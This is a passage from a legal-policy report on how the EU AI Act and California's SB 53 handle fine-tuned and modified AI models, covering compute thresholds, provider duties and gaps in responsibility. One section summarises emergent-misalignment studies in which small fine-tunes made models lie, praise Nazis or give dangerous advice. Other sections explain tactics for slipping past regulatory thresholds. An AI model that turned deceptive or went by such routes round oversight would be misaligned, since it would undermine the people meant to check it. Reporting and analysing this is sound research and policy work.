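The other reading counts only the compute the hospital group itself used, which is 1/200,000 of the original training compute, so the group isn't a frontier developer. Curl doesn't discuss the words "the person has used", which are the best argument for this reading. If only the compute behind the model mattered, the definition could have ended at "a person who has trained a frontier model". The Legislature also declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that models from such companies might need additional legislation in future.

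The narrower reading is more convincing for a small fine-tune, though the reference back to the technical specifications leaves some doubt. A company with more than $500 million in revenue that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model should get legal advice before relying on that reading. Smaller companies risk less because the civil penalties don't apply to them.

According to Curl, the narrower reading would let companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI build on open-weight models and offer abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. He proposes counting all the compute but limiting the definition to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that it would cover Google but not Airbnb. The Legislature would have to make that change.

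The original developer probably isn't responsible for the hospital group's version either. *More on SB 53* objected that the bill appeared to hold original developers responsible for third parties' modifications, and suggested adding a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted law has no such sentence. However, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, and here the hospital group does that. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also reads SB 53, unlike SB 1047, as imposing no downstream liability on developers.

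It is less clear whether the original developer must report incidents involving an altered copy. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" within 15 days of discovering them. If loss of control of a lightly altered copy caused deaths, the state could argue that the copy was still the original developer's model. A developer that learns of such a case would be safer reporting it.

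### Three modifiers who each add 30%

Suppose company A trains the example model further, using 30% as much compute as went into training it, and publishes the weights. Company B does the same to A's version, and company C to B's. Each company uses less than a third of the compute that went into the model it received, but together they raise the total training compute to about 2.2 times the original (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3).

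| Company | Compute added | Total afterwards | Share of the model it received | Share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.34 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% |
| B | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.74 × 10^25 | 30% | 39% |
| C | 5.2 × 10^24 | 2.26 × 10^25 | 30% | 51% |

Cost is not a major obstacle. At the earlier price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, A would spend roughly $2 million and C less than $4 million.

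Whether the tactic works depends on what "the original model" means in the European Commission's criterion. If it means the model each company received, none of the three is a provider. But A's changes didn't create a new model in the Commission's sense, so there is a good argument that the original model is still the one its first provider released. On that reading, B and C exceed the one-third threshold and become providers.

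That answer fails if each company adds only 30% of the first model's compute, or 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would then have to add the modifications together or rely on the general test. The final model would have had 90% more training compute than the original, so C would find it hard to deny that the model it sells has changed significantly. But C could argue that its own modification was modest, and the guidelines don't settle whether a modifier is responsible for changes it inherited.

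The tactic is much weaker if the companies cooperate. Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, "provider" includes anyone who has others develop a model and places it on the market under their own name. If C commissioned the work from A and B, all of that work should count as C's. The same should apply to a single company that splits its training into three rounds, although the Commission doesn't explicitly address that case.

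### Fine-tuning through the provider's interface

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads its data, and the developer's servers do the training and store the result. A customer that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune the example model this way would exceed the one-third threshold, but it isn't obvious that the customer, rather than the developer, is modifying the model.

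The Commission decides case by case who counts as the provider, and notes in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor. When a customer modifies a model through an interface, the original provider controls the weights, which suggests that it remains the provider. If so, the customer's version would be part of the same model under the lifecycle rule, and the customer would have no provider duties. A company with a large training budget could choose to modify a model through an interface instead of downloading it to avoid those duties.

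The original provider still has these duties, and must keep its documentation and any systemic-risk assessment up to date for a version trained on data someone else chose. A provider that accepts very large fine-tuning jobs should therefore require customers to describe their data, and should test the resulting model.

The customer may also count as a provider if it sells the tuned version under its own name. It then looks like a company that has had a model developed, and Article 3(3) makes such a company a provider regardless of who stores the weights. A customer that builds the tuned model into a chatbot for its own staff faces much less risk.

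In California, the developer that runs the interface may have to publish a transparency report if a customer's version of a frontier model is "substantially modified". The law does not define that phrase, but large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a report. They therefore largely set the standard themselves, although they can be fined for not following their frameworks.

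### Models on the market before August 2025

Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this extension to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Combined with the lifecycle rule, this lets a provider keep training one of these models and still use the later deadline.

If the developer had released the example model in the EU in July 2025 with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and then added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model's training compute would have almost tripled. The developer could still argue that it had until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that released a similar model a month later had to comply from the start and has faced possible fines since August 2026. An outsider that adds more than a third of the old model's original compute shouldn't get the extension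 either, because it places a new model on the market.

The consultation draft would have left less room for this, because it would have let a provider's own modifications produce a distinct model if they were large and significantly changed systemic risk. The final guidelines dropped that possibility.

A court could still disagree with the Commission. Article 111(3) of the Act gives the extra time to models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025", and a judge might doubt that a model with three times the training is the same model the provider originally placed on the market. The Blue Guide's principle about overhauled products supports that doubt. Even on the Commission's reading, a provider that replaced the model with one from a fresh pre-training run would lose the extra time.

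Most of this gap will close when the extension ends in less than eight months. Even after that, providers of these older models won't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify each case in their copyright policy and data summary. The concession for past actions does little to excuse a provider for data it added after August 2025.

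### Modified models that nobody clearly answers for

The most serious gap arises because the Commission dropped the summed-compute test. Suppose the original provider sells the example model after pre-training only, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company adds the reinforcement learning run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result. The total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model should be presumed to have systemic risk. But the second company used only 14% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third rule, and the original provider never trained a model above the threshold. Neither company would expect to notify the Commission or assess the risk.

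The AI Office had anticipated this in the draft. It reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model's systemic risk, so the modifier should do so once the combined compute of the original model and the modification exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines don't explain why the office dropped this test.

For a single modifier, the gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, a modifier needs more than a third of the original compute to take the total past 10^25 FLOP, so it becomes a provider anyway. The original training compute then counts toward the modifier's total, because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from.

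The modifier's position is weak even within the range. Article 51(2) applies to every general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, and guidelines can't override it. The Commission's test for becoming a provider is also a significant change in systemic risk, and moving a model into the systemic-risk class is strong evidence of one. Designating the model wouldn't by itself impose duties on the modifier, because those duties fall on a provider and the Commission would still have to show that the modifier is one. A company whose modification would take a model over the threshold should consult the AI Office before it starts training.

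A developer outside the EU can also avoid becoming a model's provider by clearly excluding the model's distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The Commission doesn't say who the provider is if a company only fine-tunes the model lightly and publishes the weights in the EU. That company is far below the one-third compute threshold, and the original developer has excluded the EU. The best answer is that the company that fine-tuned the model is the provider, because it is the first to make the model available on the EU market. It didn't develop the model, but the Commission doesn't require that of a company that builds the model into a product.

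California has a similar gap if the narrower reading of SB 53 is right. One company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another could add 6 × 10^25 more. The result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer, because neither would have used 10^26 operations on its own. This could happen even if the two companies belonged to the same group, since the law combines affiliates' revenue but has no explicit rule for combining their compute.

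A court would probably not let a corporate group avoid the act this way. The California Legislature directed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and a parent company that planned both runs could count as the person who used the computing power. Two unrelated companies have a better chance of staying outside the act, but the second would still be taking a risk, because under the cumulative reading it is the frontier developer.

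## When changing an AI product requires a new assessment

The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them, so a company can stay far below the one-third threshold for models and still have to repeat a legal assessment. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes a system once someone adds components such as a user interface. System prompts, filters and tool permissions belong to the system, so much of what developers call alignment work can change a regulated product without changing the model.

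The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists some of these by purpose in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Among Annex III systems, outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric ones, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, does the assessment itself.

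### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose, which the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

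The article and Recital 128 differ on how certain the effect on compliance must be. The article requires that compliance "is affected", while the recital refers to a change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. The article prevails if the two conflict, but a provider often can't tell whether compliance is affected until it has tested the changed system.

Read literally, the definition also covers improvements, since a better bias filter affects compliance too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a study from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), traces the concept to the Blue Guide on EU product rules. The Blue Guide's test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and it treats software updates that don't affect compliance as maintenance. Under that approach, a change that only improves the system needs no new assessment.

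The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user keeps using the system. This assessment may take much less work than the first, because the Blue Guide doesn't require repeating tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

### Who has to do the new assessment

If the original provider makes the change, it does the new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone else becomes the provider if they substantially modify a high-risk system, put their own name on one, or give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes a provider even if it makes no technical change to the chatbot.

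The first provider then stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one. The July amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. They also added fines for refusing to help. The first provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This option works for the maker of a general chatbot but not for the vendor of a hiring tool, because the hiring tool is already high-risk.

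Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and access the provider needs. CERRE points out that this duty has no similar opt-out. The amended paragraph now names suppliers of AI models, and its exception for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the paragraph would require a developer that publishes the example model's weights for free to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on them, including companies it does not know about.

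### Changes the provider planned for

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a system that updates itself from user feedback better than one whose engineers fine-tune it every few months. But scheduled fine-tuning can still be exempt from reassessment because the main definition of substantial modification excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned.

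It is harder to say what a provider must know in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. If providers had to predict the behaviour of each new version, hardly any fine-tuning of a language model would qualify.

A provider could instead decide in advance which results it will accept. The vendor of a hiring tool might plan to fine-tune the model every quarter and release a new version only if, on 5,000 test applications, equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist at rates within two percentage points of each other. The Act doesn't say whether a plan that limits changes without predicting their details is enough, but such a plan seems to be the only practical way to use the exception for systems built on large models.

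Such a plan should compare each version with the one the vendor originally assessed. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it could miss a gap that grows by half a point every quarter and reaches four points after two years. CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that these checks would increase the compliance burden.

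Providers can also choose how much to include in the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves the provider and its customers freer to make changes later.

### Three changes to a hiring tool

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on the example model and sells it to a retailer. A system prompt tells the model to score applications for entry-level shop jobs against a list of skills. An output filter holds back any score whose written explanation mentions health, pregnancy or age, and sends the application to a person. The vendor is the tool's provider, and the retailer is its "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The cases assume the high-risk rules already apply to the tool.

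#### Rewriting the system prompt

The retailer can rewrite the prompt without a new assessment if the vendor provides a field for customers' own scoring criteria and the new criteria fall within the range the vendor assessed.

The result is less certain if the retailer uses the field to give an instruction the vendor never considered, such as to prefer applicants with no gaps in their employment. This could lower the scores of parents and people who have been ill. CERRE raises a similar problem about an employer that adjusts scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, and leaves it for official guidance to resolve. The better view is that the software accepting an instruction doesn't mean the vendor foresaw it, since the definition refers to what the assessment covered. If the instruction affects compliance, the retailer becomes the provider and must do the assessment.

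A prompt that makes the tool rank current staff for promotion is a clearer case. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The retailer would become a provider by changing a few sentences. Extending the tool from shop jobs to every job in the company is harder to classify, because it widens the purpose within one listed use.

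#### Removing the output filter

Suppose 40 of every 10,000 explanations in the vendor's tests mentioned health, pregnancy or age, and the filter caught 38 of them. If the retailer switches off the filter to save its reviewers' time, the number that get through rises from two to 40 per 10,000.

If the vendor relied on the filter to meet the risk management or human oversight requirements, removing it very probably affects compliance. The retailer then becomes the provider and has to assess the tool without the filter. But if the vendor's assessment showed that the tool complied without the filter, and its documentation describes the filter as optional, the retailer can remove it freely. CERRE lists changes to filters and guardrails among those that may affect compliance, but gives no test for when they do. A retailer that doesn't know which safeguards the vendor's assessment relied on should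 ask before removing any.

#### Swapping in a newly fine-tuned model

Suppose the vendor fine-tunes the example model on a billion tokens of past applications and installs the new version in the tool. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that fine-tunes a model this modestly, without materially changing it, remains only a system provider. The vendor therefore gains no duties for the model. But the new version may score some groups of applicants differently, so unless the vendor planned for the change, it has to test whether the change affects the tool's compliance and, if so, redo the assessment. If the retailer does the fine-tuning, the retailer has to do these tasks instead.

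The vendor may want to try the new version on some real applicants first. CERRE notes that authorities could treat this trial as development work or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's general exemption for development excludes testing in real-world conditions, so the vendor shouldn't rely on that exemption.

Responsibility is least clear when the example model's developer updates the model behind its paid interface without asking anyone. The update changes the hiring tool even though the vendor and the retailer have done nothing. Article 25 covers substantial modifications by any "other third-party", so the developer could in theory become the provider of a hiring tool it has never seen. Holding the vendor responsible makes more sense, because the vendor chose to build on a model that someone else can change. The vendor can protect itself by requiring a fixed model version in its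 written agreement with the developer.

| Change | Made by | New assessment? | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt within the range the vendor assessed | Retailer | No | Vendor |
| New prompt that penalises employment gaps | Retailer | Probably, if the vendor never assessed such criteria | Retailer |
| New prompt to rank staff for promotion | Retailer | Yes | Retailer |
| Filter removed, though the assessment relied on it | Retailer | Very probably | Retailer |
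| Filter removed, though the tool complied without it | Retailer | No | Vendor |
| Newly fine-tuned model, within a documented plan | Vendor | Probably not | Vendor |
| Newly fine-tuned model, unplanned | Vendor or retailer | Yes, if compliance is affected | Whoever makes the change |
| Model updated behind the interface | Model developer | Yes, if unplanned and compliance is affected | Probably the vendor |

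A system can also become less reliable when nobody changes it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. The alarm system now receives scores that its vendor never tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse. The definition of substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so it isn't clear that either vendor has to reassess anything.

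CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria and lists of changes that do and don't require a new assessment, modelled on existing EU guidance for medical software. It also recommends that routine updates normally stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft would benefit from that recommendation and were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the study's series, though CERRE says the views are the author's own. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a vendor that had to reassess its product after every small fix would have a reason to delay fixes.

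### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements but did not change the definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I, a year later than planned. Vendors of hiring tools, which fall under Annex III, therefore do not have to assess them under the Act yet. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

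The amendments leave the requirements largely unchanged, but they narrow the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems inside regulated products will count as high-risk. They also move most of the rules for AI in machinery into the EU's machinery law.

A system that is already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Commission's FAQ still gives older dates for both rules, so the amended Act is the source for vendors to rely on.

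Under Recital 177 of the AI Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This equivalence fits older systems poorly because they never had an initial assessment in which later changes could have been foreseen, so every later change has to be judged on its effects alone.

Vendors can use this exemption to postpone their duties. A vendor that sells its hiring tool to one private employer in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to others without an assessment. It would probably lose the exemption if it switched to a new model, so the exemption becomes less valuable as better models appear. It is unclear whether rewriting the system prompt changes the "design", and vendors will be tempted to make as many improvements as they can through the prompt.

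From 2 December 2026, the amendments also forbid providers from releasing a system that can foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Refusal training and output filters both count as safeguards. Releasing an image generator without its filter could therefore be illegal even if removing the filter is not a substantial modification.

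### Why the concept doesn't fit general-purpose models

The same definition can't be used to decide when a changed general-purpose model becomes a new one, partly because these models have no intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the part about compliance doesn't help, because a model can become very different while its provider still meets every obligation. They found only the part about foreseen changes worth considering, but it is hard to apply because the effects of fine-tuning are difficult to predict.

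The argument is convincing for models, and part of it also applies to general-purpose systems such as office chatbots. A company may license a chatbot for all its staff, and some personnel staff may start using it to summarise and compare CVs. Nobody decided to deploy a hiring tool, and there is no earlier assessment to compare this use with. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The problem is harder when an AI agent starts screening applicants on its own as part of a broader task.

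### California's self-defined standard

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model but does not define the phrase, so large developers set their own criteria in their published frameworks.

| | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to change | A high-risk AI system | A frontier model |
| Who sets the test | The legislature | Large developers, in their own frameworks |
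| What the change is compared with | The initial conformity assessment | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Result | A new conformity assessment | A new transparency report |

SB 53 wouldn't apply to any of the three changes to the hiring tool, because the example model isn't a frontier model. Even with a frontier model, using a new system prompt or removing a filter may not create a modified version of the model.

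A large developer could write a framework under which only a new pre-training run or a big rise in dangerous capabilities counts as a substantial modification. Fine-tuning that removed a model's refusals would then never require a report. The state could object that the statute imposes the reporting duty and a company's framework can't narrow it, but without a statutory definition the outcome would be hard to predict. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less don't even have to publish their criteria, and they face no civil penalties if they get the decision wrong.

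## Whether small training changes with large effects escape the rules

The vendor that fine-tuned the example model for its hiring tool may have to reassess the tool, but it takes on no duties for the model, because its billion training tokens are thousands of times below the one-third threshold. Experiments since 2025 have shown that training on a few thousand examples can sometimes change how a model behaves on almost any subject, so a threshold based on the amount of training can miss large changes in behavior.

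### A third of the compute is a third of the data

For a model of fixed size, the one-third rule is really a rule about the amount of data. Full fine-tuning on D_mod tokens takes 6 × P × D_mod operations, and the original training on D_orig tokens took 6 × P × D_orig. The 6 and the P cancel out:

(6 × P × D_mod) / (6 × P × D_orig) = D_mod / D_orig.

A modifier therefore crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For the example model after pre-training, that is 5 trillion tokens. Training with low-rank adapters takes only about 4 × P × D operations, so the modifier can use up to half as many tokens as the original developer, or 7.5 trillion, before crossing the threshold.

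Nothing in this ratio depends on what the tokens contain. Suppose a company takes the version of the example model with the reinforcement learning run and fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens. This takes

6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

about 19,000 times less than the threshold of 3.4 × 10^24. At the earlier price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the computation costs about $130. The result is the same whether the tokens are discharge summaries or advice on defrauding patients. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters.

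The rule can also cover changes that have little effect. A company that trained the model on another 6 trillion tokens of ordinary web text would meet the criterion even if its version behaved much like the original.

The European Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It bases the one-third figure on how much it expects a modification of that size to change a model, and cites no experiments. Pacchiardi and colleagues concluded that only experiments can establish how well compute, or any similar measure, predicts a change in behaviour.

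### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

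The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The lower figure is the better guide to how the model behaves in general.

The original study also used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. All three training runs were of similar size, so no compute threshold could have separated the harmful run from the other two.

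Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching version caused some misalignment. When they worded the test questions like the training data, GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found it in other subjects. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

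Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a risk for a company that buys training data and only skims it. Some misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong in health advice, and once 75% were wrong in code. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause in GPT-4o's activations. They found a direction that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced the problem. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones that would give such answers. If so, the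 new data doesn't have to teach the model to be malicious, which would explain why so few examples are enough.

### Not every model is affected

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice, with different random seeds, and compared it with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Three others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, did so in only one run.

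Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models, but the test included questions about harm and safety, so part of that result may be the models repeating what they had learned.

A larger comparison found no clear link with model size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

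The results at both extremes call for some caution. Ministral also lost some general ability, which can look like misalignment in the scores. The adapters may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because they left much of its unusual architecture untouched. The researchers also trained each combination only once, although the Llama result shows that the random seed can affect the outcome. Someone who plans to fine-tune the 100-billion-parameter example model therefore can't tell from its size whether it is vulnerable.

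The measurements are also unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and the treatment of borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that the training data taught anything harmful. The result should still concern regulators, because it suggests that data no content check would flag can also change a model's behaviour.

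Careful training can prevent much of the damage. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change the number of operations, so two runs with the same data and compute can produce very different models. Among the open models, stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven affected runs and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

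### Repairing a model with a few hundred examples

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. Misalignment fell to about 0.1% after 120 to 200 examples (the number varies within the paper). Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment, even though the original problem came from code.

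The table shows what runs of this size would take on the example model, assuming 500 tokens per example.

| Full fine-tuning of the example model | Tokens | FLOP | Distance below the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 corrective examples | 60,000 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 95 million times |
| 6,000 harmful examples | 3 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.9 million times |
| The 300-million-token run | 300 million | 1.8 × 10^20 | 19,000 times |

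The repair may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the models then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the original training data, 0.41% of the answers were still misaligned.

The effect was much stronger when the good and bad examples were mixed from the start. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary test, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. A company could run the ordinary test on such a model and wrongly conclude that its fine-tuning had changed nothing important.

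Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contains nothing harmful.

### Cheap gains in capability

Small changes can make a model more capable as well as less aligned. In 2023, Tom Davidson, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools or choosing the best of several answers. They estimated that most of these techniques improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

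Those estimates are now largely out of date because the leading developers spend far more on post-training, as DeepSeek's figures for R1 and V3.2 show.

A company that starts from someone else's model can still improve it with little compute. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model. Its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it reason for longer. The test was small, and much of the ability must already have been in the model. But a company that releases such a version has changed what people can do with the model, using far less than a third of the original compute.

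### Most small fine-tunes are harmless

The experiments support this defence of the rule. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on good answers to the same prompts, misbehaviour hardly increased. A hospital group that fine-tunes the example model on accurate, well-checked records has little reason to expect emergent misalignment.

This narrows the gap in practice but doesn't close it in law. A company can have bad data without knowing it, for instance if a quarter of the health advice it bought is subtly wrong. It would have to test the model to find out, and the one-third rule gives it no reason to.

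### A lower threshold would burden thousands of firms

The Commission would have to set the threshold for the example model below 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP to cover the run on 6,000 harmful examples. Even the rejected draft threshold of 3 × 10^21 FLOP was more than a thousand times higher than that. A threshold low enough to cover this run would also cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model.

That group would be very large. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 3.03 million public model repositories created on the Hugging Face platform up to 2 September 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and found extensive family trees of fine-tuned versions. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), supervised fine-tuning is the most common way to derive one model from another measured by downloads,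 with 21% of the total.

Many of these repositories hold narrow models or compressed copies, and the AI Act covers only models supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. But if 1% of the repositories held fine-tuned general-purpose models that met those conditions, a very low threshold would create about 30,000 sets of duties.

Few people who publish these models seem prepared for that. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4 million repository descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, including those for datasets and applications. They found only about 1,500 that explicitly mentioned the Act. Most small modifiers currently have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, so this isn't evidence of widespread violations.

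The extra paperwork would also do little about misalignment, because only providers of models with systemic risk must test whether their models have become deceptive or malicious.

The compliance burden is a good reason not to lower the compute threshold, but small training changes with large effects can still escape the rules, both in law and in practice. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes combining a compute threshold with a check for new or increased risks, and simplifying compliance for smaller firms. This would direct more of the compliance work to changes that create or increase risks.

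### The "significant change" test isn't limited to compute

The Commission's general test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, regardless of the compute used. A fine-tune that used little compute but greatly improved a model's ability to design pathogens would therefore meet the test, so in law such changes don't escape the rules.

The test works less well for misalignment. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a model's propensities, and with them its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. A model that starts to lie may be no better at any task, so the only part of the test that could apply is systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so the result depends on the model's class.

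| Version of the example model | Class before the change | Could malicious behaviour alone be a "significant change"? |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No presumption of systemic risk | Probably not, unless the model has high-impact capabilities anyway |
| With reinforcement learning, 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk | Yes, if it significantly changes that risk |

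The test does little in practice for either version. The Commission says that a model below 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally count as general-purpose, but it doesn't say the same of modifications below the one-third compute threshold, and it gives no example of one that would count. A modifier also can't know that its model has changed significantly unless it checks. The test is most useful against a company that deliberately makes a dangerous change and then cites the compute threshold in its defence.

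### Original providers must anticipate foreseeable changes

The European Commission takes the view that original providers can't foresee the effects of larger modifications. This implies that the provider of a model with systemic risk should consider smaller ones in its own assessment. If so, the provider has some legal responsibility for these changes.

Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that nobody can, in general, anticipate the effects of further training before seeing the data. The experiments support this, since the same insecure code made a Llama model misaligned with one random seed and not with another. But a provider can fine-tune its own model on known harmful datasets and see how it responds, without having to predict the result of each customer's run. For the example model, training on 13 datasets of 3 million tokens each would take 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. That would cost about $16 at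 the earlier price, plus the cost of testing the results. After so many published experiments, a provider would find it hard to argue that emergent misalignment was unforeseeable.

For models with systemic risk, this closes part of the legal gap. In practice, it works best when customers fine-tune through the provider's interface, because the provider can inspect the data, test the resulting model and refuse to run it. A provider that has published the weights can warn users and make some safeguards harder to remove, but it can't inspect what others do with the model or recall their versions. Article 55 doesn't require providers of models without systemic risk to assess any of this.

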